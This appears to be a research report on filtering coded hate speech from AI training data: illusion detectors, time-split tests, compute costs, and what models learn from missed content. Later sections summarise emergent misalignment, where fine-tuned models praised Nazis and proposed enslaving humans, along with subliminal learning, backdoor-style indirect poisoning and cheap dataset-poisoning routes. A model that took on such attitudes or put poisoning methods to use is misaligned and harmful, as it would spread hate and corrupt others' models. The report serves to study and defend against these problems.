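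Chen and Soydaner used Qu and colleagues' images and added pictures with hidden digits as harmless look-alikes, which a system that flagged every hidden shape would get wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless pictures that pass, was 93.2% for the full method, 89.1% when all seven views had equal weight and 79.5% for a version trained only on the original view. Most of the gain therefore came from using several views, and a smaller part from choosing among them. Simple, untrained rules based on one altered view reached about 60% at most, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that blurring alone causes many false alarms.

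The full method made 58 errors in 1,170 test cases, a total that probably combines three repeated runs. It missed 41 hateful images, mostly ones with faint symbols, and wrongly flagged 17 images with hidden digits, or 9.4% of the digit images. At these error rates, if one in ten images with a hidden shape were hateful, only about 53% of the images it flagged would be hateful.

The method can find only messages in its library. A developer can add an entry without retraining, and the ADL's database would be a reasonable place to start. But Chen and Soydaner report that performance drops on unfamiliar families of symbols, so the method would suit long-lived symbols better than new ones.

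In a separate test, a small vision-language model answered questions about words and objects hidden in pictures. Its accuracy rose from 17.0% with the original pictures to 98.2% with altered views. However, every picture contained something hidden, and the model was marked correct if it gave the right answer for any one view. A filter that used this rule would also collect the false alarms from every view.

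### From single images to billions of pairs

Both illusion studies tested moderation of individual generated images. Neither ran a filter over a web-scale training set or measured how often ordinary photographs trigger a false alarm. They also did not count the hateful illusions online or test whether a model learns from a symbol that the filter cannot detect.

The work on MONET helps estimate the computing time needed. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Computing and storing several numerical versions of each of 103.8 million pictures took 2–3% of that, or 3,500–5,250 GPU-hours. If each extra view took the same amount, six would add 21,000–31,500 GPU-hours, or 12–18% of the project's total. The true figure is probably lower, because Chen and Soydaner's method needs only one fairly small CLIP model.

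The timing of the step matters more, because running all seven views on the original 2.9 billion pairs would take roughly 0.7 to 1 million GPU-hours at the same rate, four to six times the project's entire computing budget. A developer should therefore remove small, unattractive and duplicate pictures first.

Vision-language models need far more computing time. Writing new captions took 79% of MONET's computing time, or about 138,000 GPU-hours. Three of the four captioning models are open and could run on the team's own processors. If those three models used all of that time equally, one such model would need about 46,000 GPU-hours to process the dataset once, and about 320,000 to process seven views of every picture. A yes-or-no answer takes less computation than a long caption, so this estimate is also on the high side.

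Developers usually save money by running a cheap filter first, but that is difficult here because an ordinary classifier detects only the harmless scene. Checking one smoothed view first and making the other views only for suspicious pictures might work, but none of these studies tested this. Using a collection's date to decide whether it needs the extra views is a safer way to save money. AI-generated illusions became popular only after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, and LAION-5B contains nothing crawled after September of that year. A developer can reasonably skip the extra views for such older collections and spend the money on newer ones.

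The unknown false-alarm rate is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computing required. At a rate of 1%, a filter would delete about a million harmless pictures from a dataset the size of MONET. A developer can measure the rate with little work by running the method on 10,000 random pictures from the training set. A 1% rate would leave about 100 flagged pictures to check by eye.

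## Testing how quickly a filter falls behind

Checking a random sample by hand, as with those 10,000 pictures, shows how well a filter works on the day of the check. To measure how well it keeps working, a developer can run a time-split test, building the filter on data up to one date and scoring it on data from later dates. Most published scores come from a random split instead, in which the training and test examples come from the same months. If the fishing forum began writing "pigeons" in March, a random split would put some of the March posts in the training data. The score would then be too high, because the filter would catch a code in testing that it would have missed in real use.

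### Running a time-split test

The developer first freezes the filter by saving the classifier, the code list, the threshold and any language model prompts, and changes none of them during the test. The usual mistake is to let later information into one of these parts, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls temporal bias. This mistake is easy to overlook when a language model judges the posts. If the model's training data runs to October 2023, it may already know the codes of 2022, so posts from 2022 can't show how it handles new codes.

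The developer next needs dated examples, both hateful and harmless. Common Crawl records when its crawler saved a page, but a comment on that page may be ten years older, so posts with their own timestamps are safer. The search method matters even more, because searching for words on a code list finds only codes that somebody has already listed, which makes recall look too high. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) avoided keywords when they collected 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. They drew half of each year's tweets at random and the other half in equal numbers from ten bands of a hate classifier's scores, including the bands classed as harmless.

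Annotators then label each example by what it meant when it was posted, which is difficult in hindsight. An annotator who knows the "pigeons" code may mark a 2014 complaint about birds as hateful. One who knows "goyslop" only as slang for junk food may mark a 2022 forum post as harmless. Showing annotators other posts from the same forum and month helps. Using moderators' decisions from the time as labels avoids hindsight, but platforms change their rules, so a filter's score can change even when the filter and the language stay the same.

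The developer should report recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each year and for codes of different ages. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tracks the share of all comments that are toxic but missed, which can fall even when recall has not improved. If a filter catches 80% of hateful comments, and the hateful share of all comments falls from 10% to 5%, the missed share falls from 2% to 1% while recall stays at 80%.

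The test should cover the same topics and types of website each year, because a filter can fail on a new subject even when the codes haven't changed. Web archives make this difficult. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports that Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, and that the number of different sites doubled in one large training set and tripled in two others. A filter's score could change that year just because the pages came from different sites.

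The hateful share of the test set should also stay the same, because precision and F1 depend on it. *DRIFT* (2026) similarly standardized the size and balance of each year's training set in a test of programs that detect web addresses generated by malicious software. The programs still missed many more addresses as the gap between training and test years widened.

### Recall by age of code

A developer can sort the coded examples by whether the code had been in use for years before the freeze (old), appeared shortly before it (recent), or appeared after it (new). Overall recall is the average of the three groups' recall, weighted by each group's share of the examples. The table gives an invented example.

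| Age of code | Recall | Share of examples, test A | Share of examples, test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Recent | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| New | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| **Overall recall** | | **77.5%** | **61.5%** |

For test A, the calculation is 0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 77.5%. Both tests use the same filter and differ only in their mix of codes. The mix can also hide an improvement. If an update doubled recall on new codes to 50%, the filter would score 69% on test B, still below its old score on test A.

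Results by year can't replace this breakdown, because a page from 2026 may contain a code as old as 88.

New codes usually have the fewest test examples. If the filter catches 5 of 20, its measured recall is 25%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. With 400 examples and the same measured recall, the range narrows to about 21–29%, but only if the examples cover many codes. If all 400 posts contain the same new word, they show only how the filter handles that word.

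### Earlier time-split studies

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 reader comments submitted to a German newspaper from November 2018 to June 2020. Moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from roughly the first year and another on an equal number from the whole period, then tested both on unseen comments from the last eight months. The first classifier had an F1 score of 0.590, and the second had 0.632. The gap grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020.

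Much of the decline coincided with Covid-19, which filled the comments with words such as "lockdown" that were missing from the time-split classifier's training data. But the other classifier's score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.57, although a third of its training comments came from the test period. The later comments were probably harder for any classifier. The time-split classifier's score fell further, from 0.66 to 0.47, which suggests that outdated training data caused at least a third of its decline.

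Justen and colleagues also trained classifiers on four-month periods and tested each on the other periods. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later comments but changed little, if at all, on earlier ones. This is encouraging for training-data filters, since a filter built today works mostly on older pages. Justen and colleagues describe an Italian test by Florio and colleagues (2020), in which two classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 lost 0.23 and 0.28 in F1 over six months of later tweets. Neither study scored codes separately, so new topics may account for more of the decline than new codes.

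### Hatevolution

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models and moderation tools on changing language. They included GPT-4o, Perspective API and many small open models. In one experiment, the systems classified English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, as "respectful" or "toxic". For each year, the researchers averaged the F1 score for hateful posts and the F1 score for other posts to get that year's score, F1ₜ. They then averaged over the *T* years:

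time-sensitive F1 = (1/*T*) × Σ F1ₜ

GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.71, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Its score on other posts stayed between 0.74 and 0.76. Most of the other systems also got worse on hateful posts and better on the rest. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings of words such as "gammon", which once meant only ham but became a political insult.

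That may be true, but GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence for it. Its training data ran to October 2023, so it was not meeting posts from its future. The hateful share of the posts also fell. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, almost certainly because it called every post respectful. For such a model, the F1 score on non-hateful posts depends only on their share of the total, *p*:

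F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 30%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's recall must have been about 80% in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 30% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, GPT-4o's F1 score would still have fallen to about 0.63, so most of the apparent decline comes from the change in the mix of posts. The 2017 figure is imprecise, because the scores imply that that year's sample had only about 120 posts.

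The other experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair had the same meaning, but one contained a new word or a new sense of an old one, such as "doomscrolling" or "ice" for petrol and diesel cars. A label flip occurs when a model gives the two sentences different labels. With *N* pairs, and ŷ for the model's label:

label flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[ŷ(original sentence) ≠ ŷ(sentence with new word)]

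The term in square brackets is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Six of the 20 systems flipped more than 10% of their labels, and the highest rate was 16%. GPT-4o flipped 9.4%. Perspective API flipped 2.9% and had the best F1 score, 0.71. A low flip rate is informative only alongside a good F1 score, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never flips. Judging from the scores of such models, only about 6% of the sentences were hateful. The experiment therefore tests whether unfamiliar words confuse a model, not whether it recognises new hateful codes.

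Adversarial training did not help in either experiment. Four of the systems were successive versions of one classifier, which its developers had retrained on sentences that people wrote to fool it. On HateCheck, a benchmark with no dates, the F1 score rose from 0.62 for the first version to 0.95 for the fourth. But on the dated Reddit posts, the first version scored 0.598 and the fourth 0.592, and the two versions between them scored lower. The fourth version also flipped 6.5% of labels, compared with 3.5% for the first.

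Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared how the systems ranked in these experiments with how they ranked on four static benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and the researchers concluded that static benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance on changing language. The uncertainty is large because the study compared only 20 systems. The 90% interval for the correlation between HateCheck and the dated posts runs from −0.59 to 0.13, and all eight intervals include zero.

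The reported correlations also don't match the scores printed in the same paper. Ranking the 20 systems by those F1 scores gives eight correlations between 0.57 and 0.75, all with 90% intervals above zero. Static benchmarks therefore predicted fairly well which systems would do badly but were less reliable for choosing the best one. The classifier that came first on HateCheck came ninth on the dated posts, and GPT-4o, which did best on the dated posts, came eleventh on a benchmark of implicit hate.

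### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other systems in that study were weaker. Bokaei and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, on their Persian tweets, along with a classifier trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023. The classifier's F1 score was about 90 out of 100 for 2021 and 2022 but less than 60 for 2013 and 2014. GPT-5, which had no training for the task, also scored 60 for 2013 and 91 for 2022, so the classifier's lower scores on older tweets may not be due to their distance in time from its training data. Both systems probably scored lower on the older tweets because those tweets were harder for any system to classify or because fewer of them were hateful.

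Detection differed more between explicit and implicit hate than between any two years. A model trained on tweets from all ten years had an average F1 score of 84 on explicit hate but caught only about 4% of implicit hate. In one tweet it missed, the writer asked clerics what colour of rope they preferred, an allusion to hanging. A filter's score can therefore stay steady from year to year because the filter has never been able to detect implicit hate.

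Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, come closest to measuring how recall varies with the age of a code. They compiled 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low status. They divided the expressions into those that the language model Qwen2.5-7B recognized and those it didn't. The table gives the percentage of 490 toxic sentences that each system caught.

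| System | Terms known to Qwen2.5-7B | Terms unknown to Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 91.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrongly flagged only about 4 of 134 harmless sentences. Recent models are much better at this task, at least in Chinese. The test sentences may have been easy, though, because a language model wrote the example sentences in the collection, and many of the terms concern sex, crime or infidelity rather than hate.

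The division between known and unknown terms made a large difference only for Qwen2.5-7B, and it reflects what that model had learned, not how old each term was. Gemini's score also doesn't show how it would handle terms coined after its training. Cui and colleagues illustrate the problem of newer terms with a phrase meaning "spring mountain philosophy", which became an insult for schemers after a televised gala in February 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ended in October 2023, gave a false meaning for the phrase and misjudged the sentence containing it.

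### The AutoMod audit as a model

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) show how to test a filter already in use by auditing AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. To avoid exposing others to hate, they created streams that only they could see. One automated account posted comments, a second recorded which ones appeared, and a third received AutoMod's notices of what it had blocked and why. The team sent more than 107,000 comments from four labelled datasets, with the hate filters at their strictest setting.

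AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught only 6–7%. The team then changed one feature of the comments at a time to find out why. AutoMod evidently relied heavily on individual words. When the team replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, AutoMod caught all 110. The team also generated educational or supportive sentences that contained sensitive words, and AutoMod blocked 98.5% of them at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one.

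A developer can test a training-data filter the same way, using plain hateful posts, coded versions of them and harmless uses of the same words. The developer should also record which step removes each item. Some of Shukla and colleagues' comments disappeared before they reached AutoMod, probably because Twitch had a separate blocklist. This happened to 55% of the hateful comments about sex, sexuality and gender. In a training-data pipeline, a length limit might remove a hateful page, and the developer shouldn't count that as a removal by the hate filter.

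The audit ran only from December 2024 to January 2025 and did not sort comments by date, so it can't show whether AutoMod was getting worse. To find out, the team would need to repeat the audit with the same comments and newer ones. Results on the old comments would show changes to AutoMod, while the new comments would test how well it handled changes in language.

### No time-split test of a pretraining filter

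No published study appears to have run a time-split test of how much hate is caught by a filter that developers use for pretraining data. Thomas and colleagues come closest. They examined three large training sets and found that vocabulary, topics and document length shifted steadily from 2013 onwards. They also trained small language models on text from single years. The models predicted text less well the further its year was from the year they were trained on, especially when the text was newer. These findings give reason to expect that filters also get worse over time, but the study didn't measure how much hate they miss.

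In two of the training sets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, the average quality score stayed almost the same from year to year. This doesn't show that the filters still worked. The scores measure usefulness for training, not hate, and both sets contain only pages that the filters had kept, which would help keep the average steady.

Outsiders could run the missing test on the Dolma hate classifier, which is public and which Stranisci and colleagues have already applied to web text from 2024. They would need labelled posts with reliable dates, covering enough codes of each age to measure recall separately for each age group.

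## What a model learns from coded material

A time-split test measures how much coded hate gets past a filter, but not whether the missed posts change the model. They may not, if the code is as obscure to the model as it is to the filter. A language model trained on a thread that uses "pigeons" as code for a group of people might associate the hostility only with birds.

### The argument from shared blindness

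This reasoning is most plausible when the filter is a capable language model. Such a filter misses a post because nothing in the text reveals the hidden meaning, and the model in training has only the same text to learn from. If the model in training also misses every hidden meaning that the filter misses, the posts that get past the filter are harmless.

But a filter evaluates one document at a time, while training combines many. One thread might complain that the pigeons get free housing, another that they arrive by boat, and a third that they should go back where they came from. Each could be a joke about birds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of the word meaning people on this forum start at 1 to 1,000, and that each thread contains a clue that is twice as likely to appear if it does. After *n* threads with independent clues, the odds are:

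odds = (1/1,000) × 2ⁿ

A filter that scores a single thread gets odds of 2 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.2%. Ten threads together give about 51%, and twenty give 99.9%. Training a neural network also accumulates weak evidence across documents, though it isn't literally this calculation.

Filters are also usually much smaller than the models whose data they screen, so the model can often understand coded text that the filter misses. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3 recognized dog whistles better than the toxicity classifier Perspective API did. GPT-3's success varied widely with the type of dog whistle and the group it targeted, so both systems probably missed some of the same ones. Extra context can help a model understand terms it would otherwise miss. Example posts helped Llama 3.3 define incel slang, although those posts were in the prompt, not in the training data.

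A model can also learn a trait that none of its training examples names. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment by Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, on models including GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model examples of people who preferred, for instance, a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The data never included words like "risk", but the model became more willing to take risks and described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking". A filter that checked each choice separately would have found nothing unusual. But the pattern was much easier to learn than a code on the web would be, because all the examples in the dataset showed the same preference.

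The argument that a model will miss the same codes as the filter therefore holds mainly for rare codes. If posters call immigrants pigeons in only three threads in the collection, the model will probably learn nothing from those threads. The argument may also hold for some hidden images, when the filter and the model use the same image encoder.

A model must learn what a code means to recognise coded hate, so this learning is not harmful in itself. Harm arises when the model adopts the attitude behind the code or helps a user spread it.

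### DogBench and safety training

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses the filtered web text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, partly to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which is often called safety training.

DogBench, a benchmark published in the 2026 *Findings of the ACL*, tests how finished models respond to coded language. It uses 11,150 prompts to compare dog whistles with matched explicit terms. The risk of harmful output was about four times as high with the dog whistles.

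This suggests the models understand many of the codes. A model that took "pigeons" literally would mostly write harmlessly about birds. Pretraining probably taught the models what the codes mean, and safety training taught them to refuse open hate but not coded hate. Some models may also have continued the tone of a prompt without understanding the code.

The result doesn't show that a training-data filter failed, because a model may have learned a code from a news report or an encyclopedia article that the developer was right to keep. A better filter would then have made no difference. To measure the filter's contribution, the developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the coded posts and one without, and compare their DogBench results. The developer would also need the absolute rates, because a fourfold increase could mean a rise from 0.5% to 2% or from 20% to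 80%.

If a model does badly on DogBench, adding coded examples to its safety training is a more direct remedy than filtering the data again and repeating the pretraining, and it costs far less.

### Fine-tuning on numbers with hateful associations

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI discovered it by accident, Quanta Magazine reports. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that was not labelled as insecure. The models then praised the Nazis and proposed that AI should enslave humans. They gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never did so without this fine-tuning.

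The team then repeated the experiment with training data that contained numbers, including 666, 911 and the neo-Nazi code 1488, but no slurs or hateful sentences. When the researchers asked the resulting model how to make money quickly, it produced the answer "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

That is the closest any of these experiments comes to coded hate, but the size of the effect is unclear because Quanta Magazine gives an example answer and no rate. The numbers also had several kinds of bad association, so 1488 alone might have had a weaker or different effect. 1488 is also one of the oldest codes on public lists, so a filter that used such a list could have caught it.

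*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* separately replicated the general effect. It reports misaligned answers 40% of the time after fine-tuning on three new datasets, which Quanta Magazine describes as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, including in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, although Truthful AI's results had suggested that small models might be less vulnerable. Because the new datasets contained plainly bad advice, the replication does not confirm the result from fine-tuning on numbers.

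How far the bad behaviour spreads depends on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. The greater the distance, the less "evil" the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

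The researchers did not test numbers or forum posts. If the pattern holds for both, a bare list of numbers should have a fairly narrow effect because it looks nothing like most conversations. Coded forum comments would be a greater concern because they look much more like the messages people send to chatbots.

The effect can also depend on the subject of a conversation. Qureshi, summarising the work of Truthful AI's founder, Owain Evans, describes a model fine-tuned on a mixture of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. It usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Standard safety tests could miss this. By analogy, a developer who wants to know whether the pigeon threads affected a model should test it with prompts about birds and harbours as well as direct questions about immigrants.

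These experiments all used fine-tuning, in which the bad examples make up much or all of a small dataset that the model learns from last. In pretraining, by contrast, coded posts are a tiny share of billions of documents, and the model goes through safety training afterwards. The experiments show that innocent-looking data can shift a model's behaviour, but they cannot show how much of it a pretraining set would need to contain to have the same effect.

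### Subliminal learning

Some training data can transmit a preference even though it has no hidden meaning that a person could decode. In subliminal learning, a student model learns from data that a teacher model generates. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers instructed the teacher to love a certain animal but asked it only for sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

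A word list or a judge could not have removed this signal, because there was nothing in the numbers to recognise. But the effect was fragile. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank determines its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

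The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The table shows the percentage of answers in which a Qwen student model mentioned wolves after learning from a wolf-loving teacher model. The starting rate was 8.9%. During fine-tuning, the student always had Qwen's default system prompt.

| LoRA rank | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
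|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 15.5 |

Only the first column of results changes much with rank. The preference mostly failed to appear when the test prompt differed from the fine-tuning prompt. There was no effect at any rank for some animals, such as dolphins, or for the model Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

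Subliminal learning is therefore a poor model of what happens when a model trains on hateful web text. The effect vanished in full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, as pretraining does. Qureshi adds that the effect was strongest when the teacher and the student came from the same base model, whereas the posts on a hate forum are written by people. The finding matters more to developers who fine-tune a model on text generated by a closely related one. Checking what the generated text means is not enough for them, and using a teacher from a different model family is probably a better precaution.

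### Winter Soldier

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tested indirect data poisoning, a form of hidden influence, during pretraining. They wanted to give the owner of a dataset a way to prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds computer-generated passages to the dataset. Neither secret appears in the passages, but a model trained on the passages learns to connect the two.

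The team trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. They poisoned fewer than 0.005% of the tokens, at most 500,000 in a set of 10 billion. After training, they gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response ranked among its most likely next tokens. A given token would be in the top 20 by chance only about 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, the probability of such a close match by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

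This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a model can learn only what some document in its training data contains. It is much weaker evidence that such influence gets past filters, because the added passages were gibberish. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every one low quality, and a check for improbable text could also have removed them. Ordinary coded hate reads naturally and passes a quality filter, but nobody has optimised it to change a model.

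The secret was also harmless and arbitrary. Linking one random string to another is a much narrower change than making a model hostile to immigrants. The models were small, the method assumed knowledge of their tokenizer and design, and the team did not test whether the secret would persist through later training.

### Removing facts and removing attitudes

If a filter caught all the coded hate, the benefit would depend on what kind of thing a model learns from it. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for facts. *Deep Ignorance* compares 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. On questions without a list of answers to choose from, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

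The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after pretraining could withstand. But the filtered models could use the same information when the prompt included it. A user could likewise explain a code to a model that had never encountered it.

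*Deep Ignorance* also discusses why filtering has been less successful against toxicity. In earlier work, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. The *Deep Ignorance* team attacked filtered models by Maini and colleagues (2025) and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The team suggests that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. The team did not test this hypothesis directly.

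Coded hate involves both facts and attitudes. A model could not state that 1488 is a neo-Nazi code if it had never encountered that fact, but developers have good reason to keep the pages that explain it. The attitude behind the pigeon comment, that immigrants are pests, does not depend on any one code. A model could learn it from open insults, old newspapers or political speeches, or produce it on request by combining ordinary ideas about people and animals. Removing every pigeon thread would remove only one expression of the attitude.

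The biology researchers had technical terms to search for. They could also accept removing too much, since few people would notice a virology paper missing from a general chatbot's training data. A hate filter that broad would delete a lot of news, history and writing by the groups it was meant to protect.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Some exposure to hate may even be useful. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They filtered for toxicity using Perspective API at five thresholds, from 0.95 down to a strict 0.3. This reduced toxic output but made the models worse at other tasks, including recognising toxic text. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples before testing recognition, so the difference came from pretraining. Quality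 filters improved performance on most tasks but increased toxic output.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, the filtered web dataset, plus varying amounts of 4chan text, from 0% to 25% of the total. The more 4chan text they used, the better the models detected toxicity and the more toxic their own output became. The researchers then tried to reduce this toxicity with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a chosen trait while it writes. Up to a point, adding 4chan text made steering work better, and the steered models produced less toxic text than steered models trained on C4 alone.

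Their explanation is that a model with few examples of toxicity represents it together with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages other abilities. More examples give the concept a clearer representation of its own. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal values of models trained with and without 4chan data, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 4chan data. The improvement was clearer in the parts of the model that best distinguished toxic text, which are the parts that steering uses.

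The models were small, and the researchers say that 25% is an exaggerated share of 4chan data that they do not recommend. Because they kept the amount of C4 text constant, the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, which may explain part of the gain in general ability. They also used Perspective API's definition of toxicity, and Perspective underrates dog whistles. If steering made a model replace slurs with codes, measured toxicity would fall even though the hate remained.

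Neither study tested coded content separately. 4chan posts contain open and coded hate side by side, which may help a model learn the codes. Most filters remove the open hate and let the coded posts through. The model then has fewer clues that "pigeons" refers to people, which could keep it from learning the association but could also make it worse at recognising the code when a user writes it. It is unknown which effect is larger.

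The case for keeping toxic text does not justify ignoring what a filter misses. A developer who keeps a measured amount of 4chan text knows where it is and can label it and remove it from the next training run, but the posts a filter misses are unlabelled, and the developer doesn't know how many there are. To get the same benefit for coded hate, a developer could keep pages that explain the codes and a limited set of labelled examples of their use.

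A fairly small experiment could test whether that works. A developer could pretrain three models, one on unfiltered text, one on text without open hate, and one on text without open or coded hate, then give all three the same safety training. Comparing the last two would show what the coded posts had contributed. People or a judge model that can recognize the codes should score the outputs, because Perspective API would count a switch from slurs to dog whistles as an improvement.

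## Whether a poisoner can use the gap

Most coded posts end up in training data by accident, because their writers were addressing other people. But someone who knows that filters miss new codes could write coded posts to change a model. How much the codes would help depends on what that person wants the model to do and how many posts that would take.

### Accident, propaganda and poisoning

Hate speech usually gets into training data by accident, and some of it remains after filtering. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found it in filtered language datasets. But the members of the fishing forum wouldn't post more to make up for what a filter removed.

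Propaganda written for people also reaches models. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the English and multilingual FineWeb datasets for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They found 118 million articles, including repeated copies. Some came from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, but government-controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

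That rise is less alarming than it looks. The jump after 2024 came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Their pages fell several-fold, while the controlled outlets' pages changed far less. State media as a whole stayed below 1% of English pages. The share can be much larger in languages with little web text, and it reaches 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 ratings of government control to every year. With 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

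There is some evidence that this material affects models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained models on Chinese state-coordinated media, which made the models more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, they found that models were more pro-government in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but this result is only a correlation.

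Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have more reason to use their control of the media to shape what models write. A ministry could start publishing partly for crawlers without visibly changing its articles. Propaganda and data poisoning differ in the writer's purpose, which a developer cannot tell from the text.

To succeed, a poisoner must get text onto pages that a crawler saves and past the developer's filters. There must be enough of it for the model to learn from, and its effect must last through later training. Coded language helps mainly with the filters, and it may make the text harder for the model to learn from.

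### From a web page to a training set

Tampering with training data can be cheap. Image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Anyone who takes over an address in the meantime decides which picture the developer receives. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

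They then tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 pictures made a newly trained CLIP-type model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In another test, more than 90% of attempts made Stable Diffusion's safety filter mark a chosen harmless picture as explicit. Many image filters are built on CLIP, so poisoned data could also weaken the filters that developers use on their next dataset.

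Wikipedia, by contrast, was vulnerable because a snapshot can preserve vandalism that editors would usually undo. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. After they warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets added exact hashes, which show whether a picture has changed.

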